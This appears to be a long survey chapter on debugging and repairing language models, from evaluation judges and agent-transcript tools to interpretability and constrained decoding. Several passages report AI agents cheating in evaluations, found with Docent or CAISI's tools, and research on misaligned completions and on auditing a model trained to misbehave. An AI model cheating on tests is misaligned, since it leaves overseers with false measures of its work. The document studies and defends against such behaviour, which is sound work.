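Twelve AI practitioners and researchers tried CLEAR and filled in a questionnaire. They rated it 4.25 out of 5 both for saving time and for improving on their current practice, but only 3.83 for trustworthiness. Some found the issues vague or couldn't tell which were most serious, and Yehudai and colleagues list severity scores as future work. The study collected users' opinions but didn't test whether they found more real faults, and nobody repaired a model.

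A precise description can lead straight to a repair, as Shbita and colleagues found with a model that fills gaps in computer code. "Bad code" would have been a useless label. Their analysis showed that the code was mostly right but the indentation was wrong. In the training examples, the gaps had always begun and ended at logical boundaries, so the missing pieces rarely contained any indentation. The researchers cut the examples at random points instead and trained on the new set. The share of single-line gaps filled correctly at the first attempt rose from 15% to 72%. (The first figure comes from the chat version of the model and the second from retraining its base version, so the data may not account for the whole gain.)

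### Comparing a new model with an old one

A team about to replace a model has the narrower question of what will get worse. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) presents a Google tool for answering it. A judge compares the two models' answers to the same prompt and gives a reason and a rating from 1.5 (A is much better) to −1.5 (B is much better). Evaluators often repeat the rating several times and take the average. A wins if the average is above 0.3, and B wins if it is below −0.3. The tool then shows the results by type of prompt, groups the judge's reasons, and counts phrases that one model uses much more than the other.

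Six Google employees used it to analyse their own recent comparisons, in sessions of about 45 minutes. One noticed that her new model had answered a coding prompt with bare code, where the old one had added an explanation, and suspected that a change she had made was the cause. She filtered for coding prompts and found several more cases. In its reasons, the judge had also credited the old model with clear explanations much more often than the new one. Another participant searched for "I'm sorry" and "unfortunately" to find refusals. The participants said they keep collections of such unwanted patterns for testing.

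The study shows how people form hypotheses with the tool, but it didn't check whether the hypotheses were right or whether anyone later removed the faults. More than 400 people at Google used the tool in its first three months, which indicates demand. A side-by-side comparison can also miss a fault that both models share, because the result tends to be a tie.

### Errors made by model judges

These frequencies are only as reliable as the judge. Shbita and colleagues compared a judge's scores with those of subject experts on a set of document-based questions and found that they diverged. They re-examined the reference answers, brought the judge's scores closer to the experts', dropped unreliable measures and added more judges. The measured correctness of four models then rose by 14 to 16 percentage points, for example from 74% to 90% for one IBM model, although the models had not changed.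 Someone who trusted the first figures might have spent weeks on failures that were mostly faults in the test. The researchers took it as a warning sign that several models had failed on the same questions.

Judge errors matter most when a fault is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 outputs contain a fault, and the judge catches 90% of faulty outputs but wrongly flags 2% of good ones. It flags 9 real cases and about 200 false ones, so only 4% of the flagged outputs contain the fault. With the same judge, 92% of the flags would be right if the fault affected 20% of outputs.

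A team that knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. Let p be the true share of faulty outputs, s the share of faulty outputs that the judge catches, and f the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. Then

flagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

so p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

When a fault is rare, a small error in f can cause a large error in the corrected estimate. In the example, the judge flags about 2.09% of outputs. If the team measures f as 1.9% when it is really 2%, its estimate of the fault rate is 0.21%, more than twice the true 0.1%. The judge is still useful as a filter, because checking about 209 flagged outputs by hand is far less work than reading 10,000.

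CLEAR and LLM Comparator let users check a judge by linking every group to the original outputs and the judge's comments. One participant in the LLM Comparator study tested their agreement with the judge by hiding the scores and predicting them before looking. Averaging repeated ratings reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct a judge's consistent bias toward the wrong kind of answer.

Clicking through the flagged examples reveals false alarms but not the failures the judge missed. CLEAR excludes outputs with a perfect score from its list of issues, so a fault the judge never detects doesn't appear there. To find such faults, someone has to read a random sample of the outputs that passed.

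### Long reasoning traces

A single output can also be too long to read comfortably. One small model's written reasoning, or trace, averaged more than 15,000 tokens on maths questions. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to divide such a trace into four phases: defining the problem, a first solution, checking and revising, and the final answer. Labels inside the phases mark events such as "try alternative" and "abandonment". The user starts from one-sentence summaries and opens the original text where needed. The tool handles one trace at a time, but it uses the same labels for every trace, so a team could count them to learn, for example, whether abandoned approaches are more common before wrong answers.

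Eighteen people each examined three traces from DeepSeek-R1, one as plain text and two in different visual layouts. The visual layouts helped them summarise the model's strategy. With plain text, their estimates of how much of the trace consisted of checking were off by a median of 14.6 percentage points. With the layouts, the error was 0.3 points, but the tool displays that share. Participants were surprised by the amount of checking, which made up 88% of the steps in one trace.

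None of this made them better at judging whether the model's answer was correct. Seventeen of 18 judged correctly with plain text, 17 with one layout and 16 with the other. The problems were easy to verify, so there was little room for improvement. The study measured comprehension and effort, and did not include planted faults or repairs. Felder and colleagues also don't claim that a trace accurately describes the computation behind the answer, so a mistake in the text may not be where the error began.

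### Reading agent transcripts

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser and reading the results before it continues. Commercial agents now run for hours or days, according to the 2026 NeurIPS workshop announcement *Interpreting Agent Behavior (IAB)*. Testing them produces far more text than anyone will read. A benchmark of 100 tasks with ten runs each yields millions of tokens, according to *Introducing Docent*.

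Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, searches this material. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built it to find broken tasks, faults in the software around the model, and unexpected behaviour. The user describes a behaviour, such as cheating or flattery, and Docent turns the description into a detailed rubric. The rubric is needed because people disagree about what counts as flattery, as a Transluce speaker explained in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*. A judge applies the rubric to each transcript, and Docent sorts the results into groups. Transluce's *Docent Agent* guide recommends splitting the groups until each is specific enough for a developer to take a clear next step ("actionable") and common in the data ("prevalent").

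In one case, Docent showed that agents were failing tasks in the InterCode benchmark because the test environment lacked software packages. Adding them raised GPT-4o's score from 68.6% to 78%. This fixed a recurring fault in the environment but did not change the model. The result also doesn't show how many other faults Docent missed.

In a second case, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page attributes the drop to time-outs. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs and the older one in 29%. A team that looked only at the scores might have concluded that the newer model was worse at the tasks. Running both models with a longer time limit would directly test whether time-outs explain the drop.

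Docent's judges can make the same mistakes as other judges. Transluce's documentation describes a feature for recording human judgements on individual runs, which users can compare with the judge's. Since June 2026, Docent has also offered Analysis Plans, which list each step of an investigation with its inputs, prompts and outputs, so another person can check the basis for a claim about, say, time-outs. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also analyses transcripts. Its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how CAISI used its own AI tools to find and fix cases of cheating in its tests.

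### Comparing runs of the same task

An agent may complete a task in one run and fail in another with the same instructions. Comparing the two transcripts line by line doesn't work well, since the runs may use different tools in a different order to reach the same intermediate result. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) aligns runs by shared milestones in what the agents have found out, called information nodes. "Has the exchange rate" is one such node, whether the agent read the rate on a website or wrote a program to fetch it.

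InconLens is designed for teams of agents in which one, the orchestrator, gives instructions to the others. It represents the meaning of each of the orchestrator's messages as a list of numbers and marks a possible milestone where two neighbouring messages differ sharply. A language model summarises the segments between these points, and the developer edits, merges or deletes the suggested milestones. A flow diagram then shows how many runs reached each milestone directly, how many failed first and recovered, and how many never reached it.

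In the case study, a developer examined five runs of Magentic-One, a Microsoft agent team, on a task about rebalancing an investment portfolio. None of the runs finished the task, but they failed at different points. Some never found the right files, and others sent the web-browsing agent to the same sites again and again. The more successful ones switched to writing a program that fetched the prices. According to the original logs, browsing had stalled because the websites had begun to show CAPTCHAs. The developer proposed that the orchestrator watch for repeated attempts and change strategy sooner, but nobody built this change, so its effect is unknown.

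Five runs can reveal a common split like this one, but a failure that occurs in 10% of runs has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of not appearing in any of the five.

Five other experts each spent about 70 minutes using InconLens on the same portfolio task. They found the workload low and said the tool would save them hours of comparing logs. The evidence for the tool is therefore limited to their favourable opinions and one worked case by a developer who had helped with the design. Yan and colleagues also warn that the language model used to check whether a run has reached a milestone may be wrong, and they suggest repeating the check and taking a vote.

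### Editing a message and rerunning

Comparing runs suggests where things went wrong, and developers can check this with a what-if test. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool that lets a developer go back to any message between agents, rewrite it and let the agents continue from there. This is possible because the tool saves every agent's state before each message.

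The researchers tested it on two questions that Magentic-One consistently got wrong. One was how many at-bats the New York Yankee with the most walks had in 1977. The agents exchanged 71 messages and gave a wrong answer, partly because they tended to look up a famous player from that team instead.

The first part of the study is one of the few direct comparisons of fault-finding with and without such a tool. Six people looked for errors in two failed runs, using AGDebugger for one and a version without editing or the overview of runs for the other. They described the errors equally well with both versions, though five of the six preferred the full tool. They spent about ten of the 15 minutes reading before they edited anything.

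In the second part, eight other people received a list of these errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. Of their 24 edits, 14 added more specific instructions, such as telling the browsing agent to sort the table by walks first. Two of the eight people succeeded, and both had edited messages near the beginning of the run.

As with the refund bot, one good rerun is weak evidence that an edit worked, and it is weaker still when the user has tried several edits. Suppose the agents would reach the right answer from a given point in 20% of reruns without any edit. A user who tries five useless edits and runs each once then has a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵). Luck is a less plausible explanation for the two successes in the study, because the agents had consistently failed these questions on their own. But participants were often unsure whether an edit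 had done anything, and Epperson and colleagues recommend running the same edit several times. The developer also needs several reruns from the same point without the edit, as a baseline. Smaller effects take more reruns to detect.

A failed edit is also hard to interpret. Some participants sensibly told the browsing agent to visit three websites before replying, but that agent can carry out only one action per instruction. The plan may have been right but worded wrongly for this agent.

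The rerun also doesn't start from exactly the same situation. AGDebugger restores the web address and the position on the page, but not everything the browser was doing, and it can't unsend an email.

Even a reliable edit fixes only that case, because the orchestrator writes its instructions again on the next run. To make the change last, a developer would have to change the agents' standing instructions or their code. AGDebugger lets users edit the standing instructions, but none of the eight participants did so, apparently because they feared breaking agents they didn't fully understand.

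## Locating a cause inside the network

After the shop's employee deleted the holiday offer from the bot's prompt, two replies in a hundred still said 30 days. The prompt has no other line to delete, so the remaining "30" probably comes from the weights, which encode what most shops do. If the bot runs on an open-weight model, she can examine the activations behind one of those replies, but they are lists of unlabelled numbers. Several kinds of tool translate these lists into a readable form. Most also let the user change an activation and rerun the model, much as the analyst forced the word "dark".

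### Reading each layer as words

The calculation that turns the last layer's list into next-token probabilities also works roughly on earlier layers, where it shows which word each list most resembles. Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, present a tool that does this for the whole network. For a list x, it computes

P(token) = softmax( x / rms(x) × W )

Here rms(x) is the typical size of the numbers in x, W contains a reference list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. If a model uses one W to read tokens and another to produce them, the tool blends the two and gives the second more weight in later layers. The user sees a grid with a column for each position in the text, a row for each layer, and the most probable token in each cell.

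Brunello and colleagues asked Mistral 7B, an open model, to reverse the digits 13843234. It wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping the 3 and the 8. In the column for the first wrong digit, the probabilities rose one layer later than in the other columns and stayed lower, which they take as a sign of uncertainty. They also decoded what each part of a layer had added. Four layers from the end, the feed-forward part (which works on each position separately) had contributed an 8, but too weakly to displace the 3.

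To test this, Brunello and colleagues removed the component of the list that pointed to the old token and put in an equally strong one for "8". The model then wrote 432348313, which has all eight digits in the right order and an extra 3 at the end. They suspect that the later positions drew on an internal state the network would not have produced by itself. A stronger 8 was enough to correct the swap, but why the 8 was weak remains unexplained. The tool's diagram of information flow helps little here, because it attributes 1.7% of the flow to the feed-forward part in question and at least 1.8% to each of the other contributions at that layer.

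Single words are also crude labels. A middle layer of the shop's bot might represent "customer asking about a return", which no single token expresses.

### Describing neurons and features

Neurons, the individual units in a layer's feed-forward part, can have longer labels. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text, collect the passages that activate a neuron most, and ask a language model what they have in common. Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce did this for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model to write the descriptions, which scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures.

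Transluce built these descriptions into an interface called Monitor, which Steinhardt presented in the December 2024 NeurIPS talk *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*. The user asks the model a question, sees which groups of neurons were involved in the answer, and can switch a group off.

In its best-known case, Llama generated the false statement that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11. The neurons involved included groups with descriptions about the September 11 attacks and about Bible verses. This suggests that associations with dates and verses caused the mistake, since September 11 comes after September 8 and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When Transluce's researchers set these neurons to zero, the model gave the correct answer.

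A single corrected answer would be weak evidence for this explanation, because the question has only two possible answers and any disturbance that flips the model's choice looks like a repair. A better test uses many pairs of numbers in both orders, since a model that guesses would get at least 15 of 20 pairs right only about 2% of the time. It should also compare the result with switching off the same number of random neurons, and include questions to which "9.11" is the right answer, such as which of two software versions is newer. The neurons are set to zero only while someone intervenes. Doing this on every run would be steering, a remedy with its own section below.

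Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, which makes a short description misleading. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give the usual explanation: models probably need to represent far more concepts than they have neurons. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to separate the concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on a model's activations. It expands a list x into a much longer list f and then rebuilds x from it:

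f = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

rebuilt x = W₂f + b₂

The training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many entries in f, so typically fewer than 1% of them are above zero for any input. Each entry is called a feature. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies a sparse autoencoder that turns 3,584 activations of Gemma-2-9b, an open Google model, into 16,384 features. It gives examples of good features: one might be active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and another on misspellings such as "freind" and "recieve". Features get their descriptions in the same way as neurons.

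The autoencoder may not always be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, and traced computations through the neurons directly. This would avoid the errors an autoencoder makes when it rebuilds the activations.

### Tracing a chain of features

A feature can be active without affecting the answer. Circuit-tracer, the software library that Hanna and colleagues describe, estimates which features did affect it and draws the result as an attribution graph. It uses transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders but predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. The library fixes the attention weights at their values from the run. Each feature's input is then a weighted sum of earlier features and input words, so the library can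 calculate how much each one contributed. It draws these contributions as arrows from the prompt, through the features, to the most probable next tokens. The user hides the weak arrows, looks up the text that activates each feature, and groups and names the features.

In one example, the researchers asked a small version of Gemma-2 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". To check whether the model had used them, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and raised some California features to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.44 to 0.09, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 0.30.

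This is good evidence that these features determine which state's capital the model gives. But −4 and 10 are far outside the normal range, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to hand-set attention weights also applies here. Such changes can also have side effects. The model normally continued the Spanish for "Michael Jordan plays" with "baloncesto en la NBA". When Hanna and colleagues reversed the features for Spanish, it switched to English and wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics", a team Jordan never played for. One sample isn't enough to tell whether the intervention caused the false claim.

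Anthropic released the library in May 2025, together with a version on the website Neuronpedia that needs no programming. The company says that the graphs show the model's steps only partially. Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph doesn't explain why the model attended to particular parts of the text. The employee may need that explanation if the refund bot writes "30" even though its prompt states the 14-day period. Graphs also contain error nodes, which represent computation that the transcoders failed to reproduce. Each graph covers only one prompt, and Hanna and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to combine many graphs into an account of how a model does a task.

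OpenAI adapted attribution to bad answers in December 2025 with a method called latent attribution ("latent" is another word for a feature). The researchers wanted to know which features lead a model to write a misaligned completion, one that goes against its developers' intentions, when it could also have written an acceptable one. For each feature, they estimate

contribution ≈ activation × change in the completion's log-probability per unit of activation

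They calculate this for a misaligned and an acceptable completion of the same prompt, then rank features by the difference. Because both completions share a topic, the comparison filters out features that only reflect it. However, the formula assumes that a feature's effect is proportional to the change in the feature, which may not be true for large changes. The top-ranked features are therefore candidates for a what-if test.

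Goodfire, an interpretability company, offers this kind of analysis commercially. Its platform Silico, introduced in April 2026, includes an agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model. Goodfire claims that Silico can tell whether a prediction rests on real understanding or on accidental correlations in the data, and that it can diagnose failures before they occur in production. These are advertising claims, and the company's product page gives no measurements to support them. (Goodfire's work on faulty training data belongs to the section on retraining.)

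### Explanations in whole sentences

Natural language autoencoders replace the long list of features with ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains them. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives an activation list and writes a short description. Another copy, the reconstructor, estimates the list from the description alone. Training changes both copies to reduce the squared difference between the original and estimated lists. If the estimate is close, the description must contain much of the information in the original list.

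This objective alone doesn't ensure that people can read the descriptions. Untrained copies wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on text summaries. At that stage the reconstructions typically explained 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations. After full training they explained 60 to 80%.

The method helped researchers find the source of a strange fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case where it replied in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the first Russian word appeared and suggested that the model had classed the user as a Russian speaker writing in English. The user's message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced that word with "champagne". They saw the same early signs in conversations that switched to Chinese, Korean,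 Arabic and Spanish. This led them to look for a cause in the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated replies.

That finding is more useful for a lasting fix than the name of a layer, because someone can correct the data. The hypothesis came from the descriptions, but the faulty examples could be checked without them.

The descriptions also contain false details, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulations. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 had completed a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description of its state at the end of the previous line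 mentioned rabbits. They changed the rabbits to mice in the description, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. This worked about half the time, though some resulting lines were odd.

In another test, Anthropic had AI agents investigate a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents with natural language autoencoders found the root cause more often than agents with other tools. Because researchers had planted the fault, the right answer was known, unlike in most evaluations of debugging tools. The test didn't measure whether the agents could fix the fault. Anthropic has released trained autoencoders for several open models, and Neuronpedia hosts them, so developers can try the method.

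### When the label is wrong

A person who debugs with features relies on thousands of feature descriptions that no human has checked. One language model writes them, and often another scores them. Kim and colleagues built DECODE to find out which descriptions are wrong and why. The remedy depends on the cause. If the description omits a pattern that is clear in the examples, a better prompt for the model that writes descriptions may help. If the examples have no common pattern, someone has to retrain the autoencoder.

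Some faults become visible only when the descriptions of different features are compared. One feature was described as active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another as active only on "state". Both descriptions were accurate, but neither showed that the first feature arbitrarily excluded "state". Anyone who switched off that feature to suppress "sta" words would miss one of the most common ones.

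Three interpretability researchers used DECODE to sort all 16,384 features. Each spent about two hours and labelled 138 to 168 single features or pairs of features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. Across the three researchers' results, 45 to 51% of the features had good descriptions, and 43 to 46% were active on examples with no coherent pattern.

These percentages are rough. To check the labels, one of the tool's developers and a language model judged 233 features again, taking more time over each. Kim and colleagues scored agreement with these judgements on a scale where 1 is perfect and each category counts equally. The experts' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the labels from the classifier only 0.23 to 0.29. (The tool deliberately sends difficult features to the experts, so the 233 are harder than average.)

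Automatic scoring alone identified only 10% of the features without a coherent pattern, which matter most for debugging, and rated 58% of them as well explained. Sessions that combined the experts' labels with the classifier's identified 67 to 87%. But a plausible description can mislead people too. One expert read the descriptions before the examples and later reversed three judgements. The two who started with the examples didn't have this problem. An employee who finds a feature called "refund periods" should likewise read the text that activates it before she blames it for the "30".

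### Where a fact is and where to edit it

If she has a correct label and has found the layer that contributes most to the "30", that layer seems the obvious place to make the repair. Two well-known methods for editing facts, ROME and MEMIT, rest on this reasoning. Their developers located facts with a procedure called causal tracing and used the average result to choose which layers to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the reasoning holds for individual facts.

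Causal tracing runs the model three times. In the first run, the model completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researcher stores its activations. "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923. In the second run, random noise added to the words "The Space Needle" reduces the probability to 0.001. The third run repeats the noisy one but restores the stored activations at one layer (in practice, at a few neighbouring layers). The tracing effect is the fraction of the lost probability that returns:

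tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

If restoring a layer brings the probability to 0.6, the effect is about 0.65, so the layer evidently carries much of the information that leads to "Seattle".

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they also used ROME to insert a false answer separately at each of nine layers. They measured an edit's success as the rise in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise. If editing works best where a fact is stored, edits should be more successful at layers where the tracing effect is larger.

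It didn't. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in edit success each factor could account for:

| Factor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Adding the tracing result to the choice of edited layer explains only 0.1 percentage points more of the variance in editing success. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, but editing the usual layers still worked.

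ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editing methods, a second model, a second set of facts, and measures of whether the edit carried over to paraphrases and spared related facts. They also changed the task to erasing a fact, strengthening it, or forcing the right answer from a noisy prompt. The noisy-prompt task closely resembles causal tracing and showed the strongest link, but even there the tracing effect explained only about 3% more of the variation.

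Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information that other layers supply. Each layer adds to a running total, from which the model computes its answer. In a simplified example, layers 5, 12 and 18 add 1, 4 and 1 points to the score for "Seattle". Tracing identifies layer 12 as the most important. But an edit at layer 6 that adds 8 points to "Rome" outweighs Seattle's 6 and changes the answer, even though it leaves the stored fact alone. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They left this hypothesis for others to test. One difficulty they note is that later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, so it shouldn't be possible to add information at just any layer.

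Causal tracing can correctly measure where a model carries information during a run without showing where an edit would have the best effect.

### Later tests

A successful edit also doesn't prove that someone has found the right place. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) examined a claim that 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention in a layer) control how truthful its answers are. With the original method, changing these 16 heads worked much better than changing 16 random ones. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible change for each set. The random heads now did as well as the chosen ones, and both sets did about as well as fine-tuning across all layers. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own.

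The successful interventions on digits, neurons and features described above therefore show only that a change at those places can alter the output. To show that a place is special, the researcher has to try equally hard to alter the output by intervening elsewhere.

Causal tracing is more useful when averaged over many facts than when applied to one. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) applied it to models that fill in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. On average, tracing pointed to the early and middle layers at the last word of the subject, and edits worked best in roughly the same region. Because the match wasn't exact, they chose which layers to edit by trying them out. Even in the best layers, edits failed much more often when the new answer was several tokens long, because the standard procedure doesn't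 account for answers that are only partly filled in.

How researchers locate the components to edit also matters. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) reports tests in which researchers changed what a model had learned about a group of athletes. The edits did the least damage to the model's other abilities when researchers had selected the components by hand. Edits guided by causal tracing removed the old answers but did more damage. When the edits targeted a general collection of facts, the choice of method made little difference to the model's score on a broad test of knowledge.

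All these studies are limited because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location in advance. They trained models on the personal details of invented people, divided into groups, and let each group's details change only its own randomly chosen 5% of most of the weights. They then tested three methods for making a model forget such details and scored each on whether it changed the right weights, with 1 for perfect targeting and 0.5 for chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of the three scored 0.515, although it suppressed the addresses well. A simple method that was given the true location scored 0.915.

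The treated models differed after Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned them on other personal data and prompted them again for the email addresses that were meant to be removed. The model treated using the true location produced the fewest of these addresses. For phone and licence numbers, it did no better than the model treated with the best ordinary method.

This result is compatible with Hase and colleagues' finding. An edit can replace an answer at many different layers because it only has to outweigh the old information. Changing the weights that hold the information helps when the goal is to remove it so that it can't return. But Boglioni and colleagues had confined the information to known weights, and they warn that ordinary models may store it across many weights. The shop only needs the bot to stop writing "30", so the employee can treat the layer she found as one candidate, try the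 same edit at several others, and keep whichever works best on questions she hasn't used before.

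## Turning a correction into a decoding constraint

A correction can also become a lasting rule in the decoder, without any change to the network. The analyst who forced "dark" into one translation could keep that sentence as a training example, or she could store a rule that the decoder applies to later sentences. If she stores a rule, she also has to specify when it applies.

Requiring "dark" in the English whenever the German contains "dunkel" can introduce more errors than it fixes. For example, "ich erinnere mich dunkel" means "I vaguely remember", and the rule would force "dark" into that translation too. Suppose 1,000 sentences contain "dunkel". "Dark" is right in 900 of them, and the model already writes it in 880. It also translates the other 100 correctly. The rule then repairs 20 sentences and spoils 100, lowering accuracy from 98% to 90%.

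A narrower rule could require "es" and a form of "werden" (to become) in the same clause, as in "when it gets dark". This rule wouldn't affect the sentence about remembering, but it wouldn't help if the model also drops the adjective from "a dark street". The analyst can't tell from one corrected sentence how broad the condition should be, and needs other sentences with "dunkel", including some that the rule shouldn't affect.

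### Forcing words into a text

Her click applied a prefix constraint, which works poorly as a stored rule because few other sentences begin the same way. A lexical constraint requires only that a word or phrase appear somewhere in the output, and the decoder determines where.

*Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search* (Hokamp and Liu, 2017) describes a search that forces chosen words into the output by running several beams side by side. With one forced word there are two beams, one for partial texts that lack the word and one for those that contain it. At each step, the search extends the texts in both beams with the model's most probable next words. It also adds the forced word to each text in the first beam and moves the result to the second. Once the search starts a forced phrase, it has to finish the phrase before adding any other word. A text can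 end only when it contains every forced word.

In the "dunkel" case, "when it gets dark" would enter the second beam, where it no longer competes with "when it gets to". The search also tries "dark" after "longest" and after "begins", but discards those texts because the model gives them low probabilities.

Hokamp and Liu simulated a user who corrects each translation three times, supplying up to three missing words each time. BLEU, which measures overlap with a human reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 18.4 to 43.9 for English to German. The simulated user copied the words from that reference, so a large rise was to be expected. Each correction applied to only one sentence.

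The computation grows with the number of forced tokens. With K = 10 and four forced tokens, the decoder has five beams and must extend 50 partial texts at each step. *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation* (Post and Vilar, 2018) instead divides one beam of fixed size among the groups. With K = 5 and four forced tokens, each of the five groups gets one place, and if a group has no candidates, its place goes to another. Translation took about 0.6 seconds per sentence regardless of the number of forced words, roughly three times as long as without constraints. A small beam leaves few alternatives in each group, though. With K = 5 and four random words forced from the reference, the translations contained all four words but scored worse than translations with no forced words.

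Both methods make texts compete if they contain the same number of forced tokens, whichever tokens those are. Papay and Klinger (2026), in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*, show that grid beam search therefore tends to place common words first and leave rare ones until the end. Their remedy takes account of the words still to come:

score = ln P(text so far) − C

For single forced words, C is the sum of −ln(frequency) over the words still missing. Suppose a text must include a common word with frequency 0.01 and a rare word with frequency 0.0001. One candidate has probability 0.02 and contains only the common word, while another has probability 0.001 and contains only the rare word. By probability alone, the first ranks ahead by 20 to 1. The new comparison multiplies each candidate's probability by the frequency of its missing word, which gives 0.02 × 0.0001 for the first and 0.001 ×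 0.01 for the second, so the second ranks ahead by 5 to 1. On two tasks, this change removed the bias and led to more probable texts.

### When the forced word doesn't fit

Post and Vilar also forced various words into the translation of one German sentence, which reports a rumour that somebody was a high-ranking member from Berlin. The score is the log-probability per word, so translations with scores closer to zero are more probable.

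| Forced words | Start or changed part of the output | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | One should have been … | −0.217 |
| "is said to" | One is said to have been … | −0.551 |
| "Hamburg" | … member from Hamburg | −1.165 |
| "weak" | One weak point was to have been … | −1.431 |
| "powerful", "is said to" | … said to have been a powerful member … | −1.496 |

The second translation is correct, but the model gives it a lower score than the first. A better search would not have found it, so here the constraint corrects an error in the model's probabilities.

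Forcing "Hamburg" produces a fluent sentence with the wrong city. The nonsense about a weak point at least looks wrong to a reader, but the decoder can't use the score to reject it, because the acceptable sentence with "powerful" scores even lower. The rule's condition has to determine whether a word belongs.

### Glossaries

A translation glossary sets a condition for each constraint. If the source contains a listed phrase, the decoder must use the listed translation. Hokamp and Liu built a glossary automatically from about 100,000 translated sentences from the software company Autodesk. They kept pairs of two- to five-word phrases that occurred together far more often than chance would predict. Forcing these translations added about 2 BLEU points for German and French and almost 14 for Portuguese, probably because the Portuguese model had trained on very different text.

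Post and Vilar tried forcing phrases from an automatically extracted table into the output, and then names from a dictionary they had built from film subtitles. Neither helped, and when they inspected the dictionary they found it too noisy. They suggest that a careful handmade one might work. It could help with place names such as Aachen, which is Aix-la-Chapelle in French, because a model can hardly guess the French name from the spelling.

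Longer glossary entries include some context. An entry that translates "dunkel wird" as "gets dark" doesn't affect "ich erinnere mich dunkel", but it also misses "wird es dunkel", which has the same meaning in a different word order. Glossaries are safest for names and technical terms that have only one correct translation.

### Building a rule from several corrections

In *GenNI*, Strobelt, Kinley and colleagues (2021) complain that many debugging approaches "find issues but do not provide a path for remediation". Their tool turns a user's corrections into a constraint and shows the constraint's effect on other inputs before anyone deploys it.

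GenNI works with a model that writes a sentence about a restaurant from a table of facts. Before writing each word, the model picks a label from a small set. For example, it has learned to use F for words in the restaurant's name and E for the type of food. The user types the sentence she would have preferred, such as "the phoenix is a french pub", and the system infers the labels FFJKECT, with T for the full stop. She can then require this sequence, and the beam search discards any text whose labels don't match it.

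The tool next applies the rule to other restaurants. One is called "strada", and its table lists no type of food. The rule demands two words for the name and one for the food, so the model writes "strada" twice and invents a cuisine. The user corrects this sentence as well, and the tool merges the two sequences:

F(FJKE|JK)CT

The bar means "or", so the name can now have one word and the food can be missing. The model then writes "strada is a pub". When the user is satisfied, she exports the constraint for the live system. The first version of the constraint failed in the same way as "dunkel means dark", and the preview showed this early.

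The labels don't determine the words, however. Another rule in the paper requires a statement about whether the restaurant suits families and makes the label for "not" optional. The rule therefore permits both "family friendly" and "not family friendly" for every restaurant, and the model has to choose the one that matches the table. It did so in the examples shown. But in one screenshot, a sentence that satisfies the rule has a placeholder for an unknown word where the name of the pub, "homer", should be.

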